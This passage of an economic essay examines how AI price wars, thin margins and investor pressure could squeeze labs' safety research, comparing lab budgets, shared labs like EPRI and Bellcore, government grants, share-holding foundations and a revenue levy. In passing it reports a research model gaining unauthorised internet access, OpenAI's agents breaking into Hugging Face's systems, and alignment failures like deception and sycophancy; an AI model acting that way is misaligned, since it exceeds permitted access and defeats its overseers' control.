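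These contracts have helped Anthropic as its sales have grown. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs fell from about twice its revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55% of revenue a year later, because revenue grew faster than the computing it had already agreed to buy. If sales slowed, the same contracts would reduce its margin. Anthropic told investors that its margin may shrink whenever new computing arrives before the revenue it will support. According to Kahn, it also warned that price competition could "adversely affect our ability to achieve or sustain profitability".

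Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold them at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*). They closed just above $97, on a day when American share indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The sale gave Anthropic more cash to survive a price war, but public investors will now judge the company every quarter. SAN suggested that analysts might consider Anthropic slow and too safe if OpenAI released a more powerful chatbot first.

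### A 15% fall in prices

A hypothetical lab with revenue of $68 billion a year and an operating margin of 15% makes a profit of $10.2 billion and has costs of $57.8 billion, including $1 billion for safety research. The revenue is four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. The margin is Anthropic's adjusted one, which leaves out some costs, so the hypothetical lab is more profitable than Anthropic. If its prices fall by 15% while its sales volume and costs stay the same, its revenue drops to $57.8 billion and its profit falls to zero.

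The effect on safety research depends on how the managers set its budget. Assume that $600 million of the $1 billion pays for work that customers want, such as reliability and protection against misuse, and $400 million pays for long-horizon research.

| How managers set the safety budget | Safety budget after the price fall, $ billion | Long-horizon part, $ billion | Operating profit, $ billion |
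|---|---|---|---|
| A constant share of revenue | 0.85 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Whatever is left after other costs and a 5% profit | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| A cost of making the product saleable | 0.6 | 0 | 0.4 |
| A fixed commitment | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0 |

Premise 5 is true in its strong form only if safety research gets whatever money is left after other spending. Under that rule there is also no early warning in the budget, because the lab can still pay for all its safety research after a 10% fall in prices but for less than a twentieth of it after a 12% fall. Labs don't seem to follow this rule, since OpenAI and Anthropic both had safety teams while they were losing money.

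The third rule is closer to what happened during the price war. Nolan reports that Opus 5.5, the cut-price model of 22 September, went through what Anthropic called its most rigorous alignment testing to date. Outside groups also evaluated it, and it had safeguards that Anthropic had previously reserved for a more advanced model. Falling prices evidently did not stop Anthropic from testing a product it was about to sell, but this is weak evidence about research that isn't tied to a product, which the third rule leaves unprotected.

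Cutting all safety research would recover only $1 billion of the lab's $10.2 billion in lost profit, so managers would have to find most of the savings elsewhere. A small budget can still be easy to cut if nobody powerful defends it.

Acting on safety research can cost a lab more than doing it. *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) recommends that before approving a launch, a company's board should ask what a 90-day delay would cost. If a new model would raise the invented lab's revenue by 10%, a 90-day delay would cost about $1.7 billion in sales, more than the lab spends on safety research in a year. That would use up about a sixth of the lab's annual profit at a 15% margin, and would put the lab into loss at a margin of zero.

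### If customers buy more

Customers usually buy more when prices fall, which can restore much of the lost profit. According to Kahn, serving customers cost Anthropic $2.4 billion in the first half of 2026, or about 15% of revenue. At the same share of its original revenue, the invented lab spends $10.2 billion on serving customers and $47.6 billion on everything else. After the price fall, each extra 1% of usage brings in $578 million and costs $102 million to serve, adding $476 million of profit. Usage has to grow by about 21% to restore the original $10.2 billion profit. If serving customers took half of the original revenue, usage would have to grow by 43%.

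Demand has recently grown faster than that. Woolf cites figures from Vercel, a company that passes its customers' requests on to many AI models. By October, the average cost of a token, the small unit of text that labs charge for, had fallen to 43% of its April level, yet total spending had risen, so usage must have more than doubled in six months. Part of the fall in cost probably came from customers moving to cheaper models, so the figures don't show how customers respond to a price cut on the same model.

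A growing market also doesn't guarantee that each lab grows. When a lab loses customers to a cheaper rival, its prices and volume fall together. Anthropic has avoided this so far. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, puts its revenue in late November at an annual rate of $81 billion, up from $68 billion in the third quarter.

### Why computing is most at risk

Extra usage needs extra computing, and safety researchers use the same chips as customers. By the earlier rough estimate for Anthropic, computing would take about three quarters of a $1 billion safety budget. It is also the easiest part to cut quietly, because managers can move chips from one team to another within days and outsiders may never find out, whereas laying off 100 researchers makes the news.

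When customers are waiting, a lab has a strong temptation to sell them the computing that safety research would use. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic earned about $6.80 in revenue for each dollar it spent serving customers. At that rate, $750 million of computing for safety research could instead bring in about $5.1 billion of sales, or $4.3 billion after a 15% price cut. These figures are upper limits, because the next customer in the queue may pay less than the average one and because research can run at night, when customers use less. Even so, the lost sales could be several times the recorded cost of the computing.

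Safety researchers also compete for computing power with colleagues who train new models. If computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half, including 15% for serving customers, about $6.5 billion was left for training, research and other internal uses. (Kahn's figure of $9.7 billion for research computing is larger than the company's whole computing bill, so it probably includes other research costs.) A manager who needs more chips for a training run will look first at those already set aside for internal use.

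A fall in demand would affect safety research differently from a price war. If customers left, the lab would still have to pay for the computing it had promised to buy, and many chips would sit idle. Safety researchers could use them at almost no extra cost, although their salaries might be at risk. If prices fell while demand boomed, salaries would be safer but chips would be scarce. Anthropic faced something like the second case in the third quarter of 2026, when it had to rent expensive computing at short notice. According to Nolan, it expects to replace this with cheaper long-term capacity, which should ease the shortage.

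### What labs have done so far

OpenAI's Superalignment team shows that a safety team can run short of computing even at a company with plenty of money. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, to look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The company promised it, over four years, 20% of the computing OpenAI had secured by then. In May 2024 the team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". *Fortune* reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and never gave it the promised share.

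Investors valued OpenAI at more than $80 billion in early 2024, so it could have raised money for the team. Chips were scarcer than money, and OpenAI had products to launch. Personal conflict may also have contributed, since Sutskever had voted to remove Sam Altman, the chief executive, six months before resigning. OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in October 2024 and later that month closed another team, which advised on how ready the company and the world were for more capable AI.

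OpenAI pledged 20% of the computing it had in 2023, not of whatever it would have later. If its computing doubled every year, that amount would be only 2.5% of the total in the fourth year. A fixed commitment protects research from falling margins, but at a fast-growing company it soon becomes a small share of total computing.

Meta cut long-horizon research while it was highly profitable. In October 2025 it eliminated about 600 jobs in its AI division, including some at FAIR, its laboratory for fundamental research. Its operating margin in the previous quarter was about 40%. Meta spared the new group building its most advanced models, which it had been offering people huge pay packages to join. Few of those who lost their jobs worked on safety, so the cuts are better evidence about long-horizon research in general than about safety research. Like Google when it refocused DeepMind, Meta had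 the money and chose to spend it on catching up with rivals.

OpenAI, by contrast, became stricter about safety in 2026 despite heavy losses. Its operating loss in 2025 was $20.9 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, according to leaked accounts described in Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules*. It paused again from 20 September to 1 October, when it stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes the second pause and new rules that require a review before staff can use a research model, and another before release.

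OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. A successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

These decisions were expensive. A lab that spends $20 billion a year on computing for training wastes about $600 million in an 11-day halt if it must still pay for the chips. OpenAI accepted such costs without any profit to cover them, which counts against premise 5. The immediate cause was a failure in its own systems, and outside pressure probably contributed, since European law already required it to evaluate its most capable models. But the pauses and the shelved release are evidence of caution, which OpenAI could have increased without spending more on long-horizon research.

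Anthropic's record suggests that more money does not necessarily make a lab keep its promises. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* reports that Anthropic made a binding safety commitment when it was worth about $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and dropped it at $380 billion. This sequence makes a shortage of money an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't show that wealth caused the change, and competition from other labs is at least as likely a cause.

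### If investors stopped paying

Defenders of premise 5 can reply that none of these cases tests it, because investors' money has so far shielded the labs from the effects of thin margins. If investors became reluctant, a lab would have to pay for its computing out of sales. Suppose the price fall leaves the invented lab with no profit, and its contracts then add another $15 billion a year to its costs while sales stay flat. Managers would have to cut almost everything, and safety research would probably shrink too, as IBM's research division did in 1993. The size of the loss and the terms of the contracts would then matter far more than whether the lab had once earned excess profits.

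Their better argument is about delay. OpenAI shelved a model while investors were covering its losses, and a lab that could not raise money might have released it. That lab would be more willing to wait if its rivals waited too, because customers would have fewer places to go. In September 2026 the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for a coordinated slowdown in the most advanced models. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic will not slow down alone. He also thinks the company's core plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if that plan fails. A lab that believes this will be reluctant to delay, whatever its margins.

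Critics of premise 5 can point out that higher margins would mostly pay for things other than safety research. If the invented lab's prices rose by 15% instead of falling, with volume unchanged, it would gain $10.2 billion. If it spent all of it in the same proportions as its existing budget, safety research would get $176 million and everything else would get about $10 billion, much of it for training more capable models. It is doubtful that this would make the world safer, since safety research would have to keep up with faster progress in capabilities.

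Safety research may also become much cheaper as AI takes over more of it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had AI agents look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents succeeded, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. If agents can do work that once needed a large team, a lab could lose part of its safety budget and still get more research done. Price wars also make AI agents cheaper for safety researchers outside the labs.

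But automation shifts spending from salaries to computing, the part of the budget most at risk. It also works best where a test can show whether the agents have succeeded. Choosing which research is worth doing is harder to automate. In *TASTE* (2026), Baig, Joren and Benton asked AI models to choose the better of two safety proposals and compared their choices with experts' judgements. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people and 50% for guessing. For now, automation saves the most money in work on failures that people already know how to measure, which customers will often pay to have fixed anyway.

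## Ways to fund safety research that do not rest on one firm's margins

Governments and charities already pay for some AI safety research, and a 1% levy on the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic alone would raise about $1 billion a year. Since others can pay for the research, protecting the labs' margins is not a sensible way to protect it. But the largest sums donors have promised are in the labs' own shares, which would lose value just when the labs' margins were under pressure.

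Four questions help in comparing the alternatives: whether the funding would last through a bad year, who chooses the research, who may publish it, and whether the researchers can use the most capable models and enough computing. Researchers inside a lab have the best access to models, but the lab can veto publication and cut their budget at any time.

### Laboratories that competitors share

American utilities founded the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), a nonprofit, in 1972, while Congress was considering a federal research agency funded by a tax on electricity. EPRI (1985) reported that 473 utilities supported it voluntarily. They delivered about 70% of the country's power and paid according to their volume of business, so a utility's payment didn't depend on its profit. The utilities could easily share results because they served separate territories, so a better boiler at one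 didn't take customers from another.

The prospect of competition changed this. As the utilities cut their research by a third, they moved money from shared, longer-term projects to private ones with quick returns, according to GAO's *Electric Utility Restructuring* (1998), testimony from the audit office of the US Congress. The testimony gives no separate figure for EPRI, but EPRI's business was shared research, so its income from utilities probably fell by more than a third. If shared projects had gone from 60% of the utilities' research spending to 50%, for example, spending on them would have fallen by 44%.

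The government did not fill the gap. The Department of Energy's funding for electricity research grew by about 15% between 1993 and 1995, then fell by about 30%, mainly because Congress was cutting the federal budget. State programmes shrank too, partly because utilities had helped fund them. Some officials and research managers suggested a "wires charge" on all electricity entering the transmission system, so that no competitor could avoid paying by leaving EPRI.

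EPRI survived, and its members now account for about 90% of American electric utility revenue, according to EnergyTech's *Electric Power Research Institute*. EPRI's *Distribution Area Quick Reference* says that utilities join individual power distribution projects by funding them annually, and get the results at no extra cost. This gives the utilities a lot of control over the research and makes it hard to sustain a project that none of them needs yet.

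The seven regional telephone companies set up Bellcore (Bell Communications Research) when the Bell System broke up in 1984, but it did not last as a shared laboratory. According to the National Research Council, they agreed to fund it for about five to seven years. Each company paid about $10 million a year, a seventh of Bellcore's $72 million annual budget for applied research.

The seven companies soon began to see each other as competitors and to set up their own laboratories. According to *Telcordia Technologies, Inc*, a history of Bellcore, rumours of withdrawals started within two years, and one owner, US West, gave formal notice that it would leave when its commitment ended in 1990. Hoke, in *Bellcore May Find New Life After Sale*, also blames growing competition for the owners' reluctance to use the laboratory. The owners decided to sell Bellcore in 1995, when it had 6,000 employees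 and an annual budget of about $1 billion, according to Lightwave's *Bellcore sell-off* (1995). The defence contractor SAIC completed the purchase in 1997, for $700 million according to Tatterson. Bellcore then had to find other customers and radically changed its research.

Competition makes shared research less valuable to the companies that pay for it. Suppose a project costs each of seven companies $10 million and saves each of them $20 million. Each can keep the saving if they serve different regions, but if they compete for the same customers, prices fall because all seven have lower costs, and customers get most of the benefit. Each company would then do better to spend its $10 million on something its rivals won't have.

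AI labs already compete at least as hard as Bellcore's owners did, so a shared laboratory for improving their products would probably fail. One for preventing accidents has better prospects, because an accident at one lab could hurt all of them. But a method for making models behave as intended often makes them more useful too, and each lab would want to keep such a method to itself.

### Government grants and pooled funds

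The main public example is the Alignment Project, which the UK government's AI Security Institute launched in July 2025. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. The 60 successful ones shared £27 million (about $36 million), an average of £450,000 each. Outside experts reviewed the proposals, so the donors did not choose the research alone. One grant went to economists at Yale, MIT and elsewhere who study how rules and incentives could keep AI systems under control, work that needs far less computing than training a model.

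The project depends partly on the labs' money. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced a gift of $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, and Anthropic and Microsoft also contributed. Amazon's cloud business gave computing credits worth £5 million, according to Tech.eu's *UK's AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025).

Government money is not steady either. The AI Security Institute had said that applications for the next round would open in the summer of 2026. The institute's *The Alignment Project* now says that a similar programme is unlikely in 2026, though the institute expects to offer other academic grants. Government money at least depends on different things from the labs' profits, but the two could still fall together, as utilities' and federal spending on electricity research did in the 1990s.

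The industry's own pooled fund is smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI formed the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. They and several philanthropists started an AI Safety Fund with a little over $10 million. Anthropic alone takes in that much in just over an hour at its late-November rate.

### Gifts of shares

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, is now the largest American charity by assets. Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026) quotes a *New York Times* report that the foundation held $140.2 billion of OpenAI equity and rights to another $26.8 billion of shares at the end of 2025. It gave away about $41 million that year. In the past eight months it has approved $1 billion of grants and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to the Chinese news outlet 金融界's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构，截至2025年底资产价值约1670亿美元*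 (2026). The $1 billion is about 0.6% of its assets.

Only a small part of this is for safety research. *Update on the OpenAI Foundation*, by the Foundation's chair, Taylor, divides its work into life sciences, jobs, community programmes and "AI resilience". Zaremba's *Resilience in the age of AI* says the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million of resilience grants, but these cover biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people as well as model safety. If a quarter went to model safety, it would receive about $33 million, slightly less than the Alignment Project's first round. The Foundation has also promised $25 billion over the longer term for resilience and curing diseases, but has not said how it will divide the money.

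Anthropic's planned fund may pay for even less safety research. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares to the fund, if stockholders approve, and lets the board add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a baseline. But Anthropic will keep safety and interpretability research inside the company, because it considers this work commercially valuable as well as good for the public. Anthropic suggests that the fund might make large donations to nonprofits or help workers whom AI harms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports that the company had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its money. The founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their wealth (Ortutay, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026), and some of that could reach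 outside safety researchers.

The value of donated shares depends on what investors expect the company to earn. Five per cent of Anthropic was worth about $88 billion at the end of its first day of trading and about $50 billion nine days later. If investors came to expect margins to stay thin, the labs' research budgets, the foundations' assets and the fortunes of employees who donate would shrink together.

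Independent researchers depend on these fortunes too. When OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in the nonprofit Redwood Research to help investigate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood is funded by a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, as Anthropic has since done.

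Donors who hold shares in AI labs can reduce their dependence on the labs' profits by selling some. A foundation that sold $10 billion of shares, invested the money elsewhere and spent 4% a year could give away $400 million a year even if every AI lab lost money. Selling would weaken the OpenAI Foundation's influence over OpenAI, though, because that influence comes partly from its shares.

A wealthy donor can fund safety research quickly and on a large scale, as Coefficient Giving has done. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, so a fortune made at one dominant company now pays for research on other companies' models. It has promised up to $160 million to Resolution, an independent alignment group, which is more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*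 says the decision took six weeks. The group will buy plenty of computing, but it plans no large training runs and can't match the value of the shares labs give their staff. Resolution has no other funder for now, so Coefficient Giving could end the work as easily as a lab could close a team.

The table gives rough judgements on the four questions.

| Source of money | In a bad year for AI labs | Who chooses the research | Who decides on publication | Models and computing |
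|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's own budget | At risk | The lab | The lab | Best |
| A laboratory that labs share | At risk if members leave | The members | Usually the members | Good if members supply them |
| Government grants | Depends on politics | Officials and reviewers | Usually the researchers | Limited |
| A foundation holding a lab's shares | Falls with the share price | The foundation | Usually the researchers | Limited |
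| A foundation with other investments | Mostly safe | The foundation | Usually the researchers | Limited |

### A levy on AI revenue

A government could also require every lab to pay a fixed share of its revenue into an independent research fund, much as local telephone companies paid AT&T a licence fee. The table shows what 1% would raise, based on the latest revenue figures given earlier.

| Revenue covered | $ billion a year | A 1% levy raises, $ billion |
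|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, late November 2026 | 81 | 0.81 |
| OpenAI, first quarter of 2026 | 23 | 0.23 |
| Both | 104 | 1.04 |
| Both, plus all of Alphabet | 614 | 6.1 |

The total for the two labs is probably too low, because OpenAI's figure is more than six months old. Google is harder to include, because legislators would have to decide whether an advertisement beside an AI-written answer counts as AI revenue.

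A levy is a much cheaper way to fund safety research than higher margins. A 15% price rise would bring safety research at the invented lab only $176 million, while a 1% levy on its $68 billion of revenue would raise $680 million. The levy would also be more stable in a price war, since a 15% fall in prices would eliminate the lab's profit but reduce its levy only to $578 million. Customers who moved to another lab would still be paying toward the levy, though those who ran open-weight models on their own computers might not be.

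Labs would probably pass much of the levy on to customers. A business that spends $10,000 a month on AI would pay up to about $100 more, which is small compared with the price cuts of 2026. A lab that could not raise its prices would have to absorb the levy. For Anthropic, the levy would have been $170 million in the third quarter, or about 12% of its operating profit excluding the charitable charges. Absorbing it would reduce a lab's margins, and if premise 5 is right, some research inside the labs would probably be lost.

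Labs might also cut their own research because the fund was paying for similar work. If the invented lab paid $680 million and dropped its $400 million of long-horizon research, total research funding would rise by only $280 million, and the researchers with the best access to its models would lose their jobs. The government could give a discount to labs that kept up their own spending, but this would give labs a reason to relabel ordinary training as safety research.

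The fund might also struggle to spend the money well. The Alignment Project's reviewers rejected most of its 800 applicants, and even giving all of them its average grant would have cost about $480 million, less than half of one year's levy. The fund could easily spend the rest on computing, since the whole levy would cover only about ten days of what Anthropic spends on computing.

Access is the hardest problem to solve with money, because a lab can keep outsiders away from its unreleased models or set conditions on what they publish. The AI Security Institute says its own staff have priority access to top models, but few of the academics it funds can expect the same. A law could require labs to admit qualified researchers and let them publish after a short delay for fixing security flaws. Such a law would cost far less than the levy and make any outside funding more useful.
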